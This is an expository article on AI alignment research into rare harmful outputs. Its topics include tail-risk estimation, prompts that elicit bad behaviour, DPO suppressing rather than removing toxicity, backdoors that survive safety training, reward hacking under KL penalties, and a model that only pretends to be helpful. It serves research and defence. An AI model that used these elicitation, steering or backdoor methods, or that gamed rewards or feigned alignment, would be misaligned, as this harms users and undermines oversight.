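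## What happens to rare harmful behaviour?

Reinforcement learning often misses correct solutions that the model almost never samples, and it misses rare harmful outputs for the same reason. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), so one harmful response per million would still mean thousands of harmful responses daily.

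### Why training stops correcting rare outputs

RL directly lowers the probability of a response only when the model samples that response during training and the reward model scores it. If a response has a probability of 10⁻⁷, it appears 0.1 times on average in a million samples, so about nine in ten runs of that size never produce it. The formula for the exact target lowers the probability of a low-scoring response even if the model never samples it.

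Even an algorithm that computed every update exactly would slow down. In the equation that Sinha and colleagues derived for competing outcomes, the probability of an outcome multiplies its advantage. The log-probability of a bad response therefore falls at a rate roughly proportional to its current probability p, which means that 1/p grows at a constant speed:

1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) + k·t,

where k depends on the reward gap and the learning rate. If training takes an hour to bring a bad response from 1% to 0.1%, the next tenfold reduction takes ten hours, and the one from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ takes about six weeks. A KL penalty doesn't help, because the same factor p multiplies it.

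This calculation treats every response separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) describe two indirect ways for an unsampled response to become rarer. Raising the probability of other responses leaves less probability for it, and penalising one bad response can also suppress similar ones. The second effect may be large. For example, an assistant that learns to refuse questions about dangerous doses in general becomes less likely to recommend doses it never wrote in training. The harmful outputs that remain are probably those least similar to the ones penalised in training.

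### Searching for bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues propose a method called RePULSe, which looks for bad outputs instead of waiting for them to appear. It trains a second model to write responses that earn a low reward but that the main model might still produce. The second model's target is

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)·exp( −c·r(x,y) ),

where π is the main model in its current state and c is a positive constant. This is the reweighting formula with the sign of the reward reversed. Applied to the reference model in the headache example with c = 10, it raises the overdose from one in a million to 4.3%, so a batch of 64 responses contains about three.

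Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The main model writes responses, and ordinary RL makes the better ones more likely.
2. The second model writes responses and learns to match σ more closely.
3. The algorithm weights the second model's responses to correct for the remaining difference from σ.
4. The algorithm lowers the main model's probability of those responses.

The second model learns by minimizing KL(σ‖q), where q is its own distribution. This divergence penalizes q for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under σ, which suits a search for many kinds of bad output.

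Zhao and colleagues show the effect most clearly in an experiment with DistilGPT2, a very small model. They trained it to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact total probability of all completions containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler RL method reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, while the average reward stayed almost the same.

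They also trained two small chat models, SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a threshold, set low enough that most such responses were egregious. RePULSe draws two sets of responses per step, so they gave it half as many updates as the other methods to equalize the number of samples. It still achieved a better trade-off between average score (reward minus the KL penalty) and the frequency of bad responses. Automated attacks on ten held-out prompts also appeared to succeed less often against it, though ten prompts is a small sample.

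These larger experiments provide little evidence about outputs as rare as one in a million. Each trained copy of the Llama model generated only 10,000 test responses, so only the two-token experiment measured very low probabilities. The same reward model identified bad responses in both training and testing. If the reward model mistakenly scored the overdose highly, the search would miss it and the test would count it as good. RePULSe also did worse than standard methods that were given twice as many updates when the KL penalty was weaker and training was further from finished.

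Zhao and colleagues point out that with a KL penalty, the exact target gives bad outputs some probability, so a model that gives them less must score lower on the objective. The difference can be tiny, though. Removing a response of probability p from the target and rescaling the rest produces a distribution about p nats from the target, which lowers the objective by about β·p. For the overdose at β = 0.5, that is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ reward points. A noticeable loss of reward would therefore come from side effects on other responses, not from removing the rare response.

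### Measuring rates that ordinary tests miss

Most safety tests draw one or a few responses per prompt. Angell and colleagues compared drawing one response per prompt with drawing 10,000. They used 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a publicly available safety benchmark. The single responses came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
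|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All five models had been through safety training. The figures in the right-hand column may be too high, because an automatic judge decided which responses were harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if none were harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Still, the increase for every model suggests that for many requests a harmful response has a low but not negligible probability.

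Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so they use importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful responses more likely, sample from this steered model q, and correct for the steering:

P(harmful) = average of h(y)·π(y|x)/q(y|x), with y drawn from q.

Let h(y) be 1 if a response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the steered model q's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely under q as under the original model π. If we draw 500 samples from q, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimated rate of harmful responses under π is 10⁻⁴. If we drew the 500 samples from π instead, we would have only about a 5% chance of finding a harmful response.

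The choice of q matters because strong steering produces more harmful responses, but they may be unlike those of the original model. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the steered model with the original, or let the original finish a response that the steered one began, and tune these settings on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates agreed with those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

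Direct sampling with 10,000 responses finds an event of probability 10⁻⁴ only once on average, so it cannot confirm much smaller estimates, and some reported estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². Importance sampling is correct on average, but if the steered model almost never writes one kind of harmful response, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low.

The rates also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without telling it to make them adversarial. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful responses was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original and 19% for the worst rewording. The second rate is about 200,000 times the first, although it is the highest of 25. The average rate can therefore be low even when a few prompts are dangerous. If one prompt in a thousand has a rate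 of 10⁻³ and the others have a rate near zero, the average is about one in a million.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, creates variations of them, and repeats the selection with a higher threshold. It then multiplies the fractions of prompts that passed each threshold to estimate how likely the behaviour is. If 10% of the first group pass the first threshold, 10% of the second group pass the second, and 30% of the third group pass the last, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

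The method estimated the probability of extremely long responses from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. It also measured repetitive text in the ten open-weight models. The probabilities apply to artificial prompts, which the method builds by choosing tokens near random points in another model's vocabulary space. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating these probabilities as rates in actual use.

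### Forecasting from evaluation to deployment

A developer can't test every prompt that users will send, so Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast rare behaviors in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each evaluation prompt, they find the probability p of the harmful behavior and convert it to the score −log(−log p). They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it to rarer prompts.

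Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. Making prompts ten times rarer has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 in size. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 is forecast to have a risk of at least 0.2%, and one in a million a risk of at least 6.5%, even if the evaluation contained no harmful responses.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested these forecasts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic and eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 evaluation prompts were too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the highest actual risk was typically 5 times the forecast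 for the best-predicted model and 246 times for the worst. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

They identify two main reasons such forecasts can be too low. The true curve may bend upward beyond the evaluation data, or a dangerous kind of prompt may be missing from those data. If that kind makes up one prompt in 1,000, an evaluation of 44 prompts misses it 96% of the time, while a deployment of 10,000 prompts contains about ten of them. No method of fitting the line can recover information that the evaluation prompts don't contain.

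The result does not mean forecasts are always too low. An evaluation set of 44 is very small, and the reported errors come from each model's worst deployment size. In a related test with Qwen3-0.6B, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest risk among ten times as many prompts as they evaluated. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. An offensive first word is also a crude stand-in for a harmful response.

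Angell and colleagues report more accurate forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates. They randomly chose 30% of the rewordings as the evaluation set and used it to predict the worst risk in the rest. This test was easier because the remaining set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its risks follow the forecaster's line. In their most cautious version, which changed the model very little, the squared forecast error on toxic prompts fell by a factor of 3.2. In earlier runs with a stronger method, the models began to open every reply with asterisks, and most replies to ordinary prompts consisted of little else. The risk score was based only on the first word, so this collapse appeared as a large gain in safety, with the highest risk falling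 by dozens of orders of magnitude.

### A prompt as further evidence

Users can also choose prompts that make a rare behavior common. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) analyze how much text this takes in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good on a behavior such as honesty. It treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

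P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

P₋ writes badly behaved text, P₊ writes the rest, and α is the prior weight of P₋. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds of P₋ against P₊ to

[ α/(1 − α) ]·[ P₋(s)/P₊(s) ].

The prompt is evidence about which source is writing. Suppose the odds of the harmful source start at 10⁻⁶ and each sentence of the prompt is four times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After nine sentences the odds are 0.26, and after ten they are 1.05, so the harmful source is now the more likely one. If the initial odds had been a thousand times lower, the user would have needed only five more sentences to reach this point.

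The theorem relies on two assumptions. After any prompt whatever, the expected score of P₋ must be no higher than some negative number γ. And each additional sentence drawn from P₋ must, on average, favor P₋ over P₊ by at least d nats, where d would be log 4 in the example. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

(1/d)·( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

sentences that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. With ε = 0.1, the example needs 13 sentences. The proof also supplies a way to find such a prompt, which is to sample it from P₋.

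Common defenses force the user to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. Best-of-N adds log N to the sum in parentheses, so choosing the best of 16 responses means the user in the example has to write two more sentences. If the developer puts an instruction to behave well before the user's text, the required length grows in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, and the user has to write enough to outweigh them.

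The argument also applies to the reweighted target if the base model is such a mixture. Because suppression has a lower bound, the reward can reduce the odds of harmful responses only by a finite factor. If harmful responses score two points below harmless ones and β is 0.1, that factor is exp(20), and the number of sentences rises from 10 to 25. A real model may do worse on unusual prompts, since training may never have applied the penalty there.

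The assumptions leave out much of how chat models work. The theorem treats the user's words and the model's words as one continuous text, so a hostile message counts as evidence that the model is hostile. Chat training teaches models to distinguish the two, and a model can learn to answer a hostile message with a refusal. Training on adversarial prompts can therefore break the assumption that P₋ stays harmful after every prompt. The tenth similar sentence also probably provides less evidence about the source than the first, and the evidence may eventually run out, although Wolf and colleagues can relax the requirement on d to let it shrink slowly with length. Finally, the PosteriorBench experiments found that prompted models do not follow exact conditioning closely.

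Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show an unwanted behavior and prompted the original chat model with the copy's text. The original stopped behaving well after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the model's probabilities. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The agreement between the estimate and the result is encouraging for the theory, but a model that imitates the text before it would behave in much the same way.

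Wolf and colleagues found that d was about five times larger for the chat version of the model than for the pretrained version. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. However, the fine-tuned copy they used to approximate P₋ may not match it closely.

### What DPO leaves in the weights

A model could stop producing harmful text because it has lost the ability or because something now suppresses it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters and no earlier alignment training. They trained it with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

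They then looked at individual neurons. Each neuron in the layers they studied has one vector that determines when the neuron is active and another that it adds to the model's running state. Some neurons add vectors that make insults and obscenities more likely. DPO barely changed these vectors or any other weights. The cosine similarity between each parameter before and after training was above 0.99. These small changes together shifted the model's running state so that the neurons promoting insults and obscenities were less active.

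Small changes in the weights are weak evidence by themselves, because thousands of them can add up to a large change in behavior. Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence by making just seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, which returned the score to 0.458 without reducing the model's general fluency. DPO had therefore left in place the components needed to produce toxic text.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), a team that included the earlier paper's first author, revised the explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each pretrained model, they set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO to measure how much of the fall in toxicity those neurons could explain. In the table, a share above 100% means that changing the neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

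| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share explained by the 256 most toxic neurons | Share explained by four broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The four groups include neurons that push toward toxicity, which DPO made less active, and neurons that push against it, which DPO made more active. Slightly more than half of all neurons shifted toward less toxicity and the rest shifted toward more, so the improvement was the net result of many opposing changes. Yang and colleagues say that the four groups match or exceed DPO's effect, which somewhat overstates the result for Llama and Gemma.

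Both papers support the view that DPO mostly suppresses toxicity without erasing what the base model learned. In all four of the later paper's models, the vectors that neurons add to the running state barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the original and trained versions. The revision matters for anyone hoping to remove the behavior completely, because deleting a few hundred toxic neurons would leave most of the mechanism untouched.

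Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights change so little because of the KL penalty. That may be part of the reason, but the penalty applies to output probabilities and does not restrict the weights directly. A low learning rate and a short training run would also keep the weights close to their starting values.

The steering experiments by Angell and colleagues give more recent evidence from five fully trained chat models. Adding a vector to the activations, without retraining, made harmful responses much more common in all five. The same vector could also disrupt the model in other ways, so the stronger evidence is that the unmodified models sometimes gave harmful responses too. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that removing a carefully chosen 3% of a model's parameters can undo its safety training. These results concern models that anyone can download and modify. A user who can only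 send prompts to a company's assistant cannot directly change its activations or weights.

### Behavior planted during pretraining

In an ordinary model, it is hard to prove that a harmful behaviour came from pretraining. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in the pretraining data and checking for it after post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), with four kinds of behaviour and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four measurably persisted after SFT and DPO. Safety training had largely removed the fourth, a tendency to comply with harmful requests.

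As with political stances, post-training seems to change mainly what its examples address. Safety data contain many refusals of harmful requests, which directly counter a tendency to comply, but they are much less likely to contain examples that counter, say, a false belief about an obscure subject.

A behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions is even harder to remove, because post-training may never include a prompt that triggers it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) planted conditional behaviours through fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and found that these behaviours could survive SFT, RL and adversarial training, especially in the largest models. Sampling more responses to the usual training prompts would not solve this, because the model behaves well on those prompts every time.

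## Does staying close to the base model protect against a wrong reward?

Developers deliberately keep an aligned model close to its prior, even though this helps preserve rare harmful outputs. A reward model captures the qualities that raters noticed but misses much of what makes a response usable, such as grammar, general knowledge and ordinary decency, which the prior supplies. When Xiao and colleagues removed the prior from the objective, their model wrote unnatural sentences.

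The prior also limits the damage from errors in the reward. A reward model is most reliable on text similar to what raters compared, and a KL penalty keeps the trained model's output close to such text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this penalty the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026.

KL divergence is an average over responses, however, so a small value can still allow large changes in rare behavior. With a limit of one nat, a model can raise the probability of a behavior from one in a million to 9.5%. With a limit of 13.8 nats, it can show that behavior in every response.

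### How far is too far?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

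The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d·(a − b·d), and RL: d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. By these formulas, the whole gain is gone at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-N and at 7.4 times for RL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

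Staying close to the base model protected the gold score, but the KL penalty protected it no better than other ways of staying close. At any given divergence, runs with the penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without it, but the same gold score. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO also limits each update, which keeps the model from moving away quickly even without a penalty.

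Later experiments found more benefit from the penalty, but also found alternatives to it. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses, the penalty was unnecessary, and some good models were so far from the reference that a penalty would have ruled them out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty worked decently, but penalizing large gradients usually worked better.

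DPO has the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

The safe distance should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

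σ·√( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K accounts for the early rise in the gold score that Gao and colleagues measured, which roughly followed the square root of the divergence. If rewards are normally distributed, π* raises their average by σ²/β and lies σ²/(2β²) nats from the prior, so the gain is exactly σ·√(2K). The part with M limits how large a budget is worth using. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

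To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score and plain log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to favor either. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The pattern held for best-of-N and for exponential reweighting of a fixed set of samples. The researchers did not train any model with RL.

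The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalizes. And the bound levels off as K grows, so it does not explain why the gold score fell in the earlier experiments.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the protection depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. The reward is V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. Extreme errors are more common when X has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth and financial returns have heavy tails, while normal distributions have light ones.

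Suppose that under the reference model the error exceeds t with probability t⁻², which is a heavy tail. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². If a model moves 0.5% of its probability onto such responses and otherwise behaves like the reference model, it gains more than 5,000 units of reward. The KL divergence is

0.005·log( 0.005/10⁻¹² ) + 0.995·log( 0.995 ) ≈ 0.11 nats.

If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 0.11 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.47.

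Each row of the table shows a way to gain at least 5,000 units. With the heavy tail, larger errors allow the same gain with an even smaller departure from the base model.

| Size of error | Probability under the reference model | Probability after training | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Over 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.5% | 0.11 | 17.0 |
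| Over 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0005% | 0.00014 | 17.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true quality has a light tail, these models are no better than the reference model. They would also be hard to detect. Someone who reads 100 responses from the model in the middle row has a 61% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

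In this example Z(x) is infinite at every β, so the target π* does not exist. A real model has a finite number of possible responses, which makes Z(x) finite, but almost all of the target's probability could still go to the most extreme errors.

Light-tailed errors do not cause this harm if they are independent of quality. The factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), and the error factor, exp(X/β), averages to the same constant at every level of quality. The target therefore weights each level of quality exactly as it would if the reward had no errors. If quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as β shrinks.

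Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but were ambiguous on random strings of tokens. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. If the Llama model produced the best string they found 1% of the time, this would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but less than 0.03 units of reward, so the KL penalty easily deters this kind of exploitation. No search can cover all possible strings, but the evidence suggests that these two reward models have light tails.

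Light tails alone would not explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward's errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, selecting harder lowers average quality even though no tail is heavy. Quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 5 average only 0.36, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses with large positive errors.

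Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested how heavy-tailed rewards affect training. Open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially, for example by raising scores to the eighth power while keeping their signs. A score of 1 stays 1, but a score of 2 becomes 256. When they trained a small Qwen model on such rewards with a KL penalty, the scores it received from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

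The collapse did not occur when Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. At order 2 it equals log Σ π(y)²/π0(y), and the last column of the table shows that this penalty does not shrink as the errors grow. They found the same difference between the two penalties when they trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens. However, Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for orders above 1, and they gave both the same weight, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

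*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier blog post on the same results, suggests the simpler remedies of capping how much any action's odds can rise or keeping the reward within fixed limits. Best-of-N already has such a cap, since no response can become more than N times as likely. Limiting the reward has a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. If a trading agent's reward can't fall any further after a large loss, the agent has no reason to avoid a huge one.

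According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, heavy tails are probably more common in rewards based on real-world outcomes, such as money earned, than in scores for text. One reader commented that true quality may have an equally heavy tail in those settings, in which case the post's theorems do not determine whether optimization helps or harms.

### Imitating someone trustworthy

Even with light-tailed errors, staying close to the base model is only as safe as the base model itself. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model that has learned to predict a trusted person. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the base model gives it a probability of 0.1% because its data is limited. The base model is still an excellent imitation, since the person's KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. Yet RL can make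 the action certain with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model, and the resulting model's KL divergence from the person is infinite.

The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where a careful predictor should be least certain. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any program that predicts the person well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts actions that maximize the reward. Both programs fit all data collected before the event equally well, so the predictor must keep giving the second one some weight.

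Each extra bit of program length halves that weight. If describing the event and the new behavior takes 20 bits, an RL agent can wait for the event and then switch to the new behavior with a total KL divergence from the base model of at most 13.9 nats, however long it continues. More data about the person helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

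To look for the effect in a real model, they had Mixtral, an open base model, play both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They used RL to train the teacher to get replies from the student that a small sentiment model would rate as positive. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. Both budgets are tight by the standards of ordinary training. For example, the DPO model that Song and colleagues trained to write summaries ended up 44.9 nats from its reference.

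The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, the base model also predicted more silence, so most of the teacher's divergence from it came at the start and continued silence added almost none. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation.

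When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, so a small divergence per token gives little reassurance about an agent that acts for a long time.

A budget of 10 nats can allow a trained model to always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. If they are right, the trained model was further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them, as the theory predicts.

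The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence is a simple behavior that the base model could not rule out, and RL exploited this. But an obvious flaw in the reward favored silence, which was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The theorem concerns agents capable enough to find plans that maximize reward by escaping human control, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show that failure. The theorem also assumes an ideal predictor that is impossible to build. It proves that a harmful policy close to the base model exists, not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues reply that a flaw in ideally careful prediction should worry developers whose models are becoming better predictors.

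One proposal is a more cautious base model, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the data. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The cautious model uses 60% and 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the true description of the trusted person is among the plausible explanations, the cautious model never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A KL budget measured from the cautious model is then at least as strict as one measured from the person.

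Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows a practical way to build this model. Staying close to human behavior may also keep a system from outperforming people at some tasks.

### A helpful AI or one that pretends

Even if every score is correct, the scores may not determine what kind of model training produces. Some alignment researchers hope to use language models purely as predictors, and regard RLHF as a way of choosing which text the model predicts. A reward for helpfulness might select "the words of a helpful AI" or, just as easily, "the words of an AI pretending to be helpful". The pretending AI would give the same answers during training but could act differently later.

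If the base model is a mixture of such authors, Bayes' rule shows when the prior determines which one is more likely. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of the sincere author. If both authors earn the same reward, the odds stay the same at every β. If the pretender earns 0.02 more reward by flattering the raters, the odds fall to 13 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, they favor the pretender by about 5 million to 1.

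This calculation goes beyond the formula for π*, which applies to responses one prompt at a time. The formula doesn't describe how a network generalizes from its training prompts to others, and nobody has measured the odds of such authors in a real base model. The nearest evidence is that conditional behaviors survived safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, but the researchers had planted those behaviors themselves.

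Making the condition explicit doesn't remove the ambiguity. Even if the reward is based on people's estimates of the probability that a response has some yes-or-no property, a pretender's answers can have that property too.

Others see closeness to the base model as a temporary measure. On this view, the KL penalty slows the model's changes so that developers have time to update the reward model with new comparisons, and the lasting solution is a reward that captures what people want. Such a reward depends on people being able to judge the answers. Researchers who doubt that feedback will ever reliably reward truth on hard questions have more reason to rely on the base model.

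## How much changes when the base model itself is changed?

Most comparisons between aligned models leave the cause of a difference uncertain. Llama and Gemma reward models, for example, differ in architecture and developer as well as in pretraining text. The most direct test of inheritance is to pretrain several models on different text, keep everything else the same, including post-training, and compare the results.

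Under the odds rule, post-training multiplies the odds of a behavior by the same factor in every model, so the ratio between two models' odds should stay the same in this test. Suppose one base model misbehaves 50% of the time and another 10%, so the first has nine times the odds. Post-training that divides the odds by three lowers the rates to 25% and 3.6%, and the ratio of the odds is still nine.

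### Text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns such behavior from this text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a last stage of pretraining called "midtraining".

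One model was trained on ordinary, unfiltered text. For another, a keyword filter removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI always chooses well in the documents for some models and always badly in those for others. These documents made up about 1% of the text when the researchers added them throughout pretraining. Some models received them only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

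The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it either the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions, and the rest were held back to test generalization. All models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 260,000 comparisons.

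The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions. The prompt used after post-training described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The last column is calculated from the other two and would have the same number in every row if the simple prediction were right.

| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 0.62 |
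| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 27.7% | 0.86 |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% | 1.0 |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% | 2.5 |
| Well-behaved AI, at the very end | 0.9% | 9.4% | 11 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% | 0.26 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% | 0.36 |
| Misaligned AI, at the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% | 0.27 |

Pretraining affected how often the models misbehaved, even after post-training. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model's odds of misalignment were 8.0 times as high before post-training and 4.9 times as high afterward. On the held-back questions, the rates were 7% and 31%, so the effect extended beyond the scenarios in the documents.

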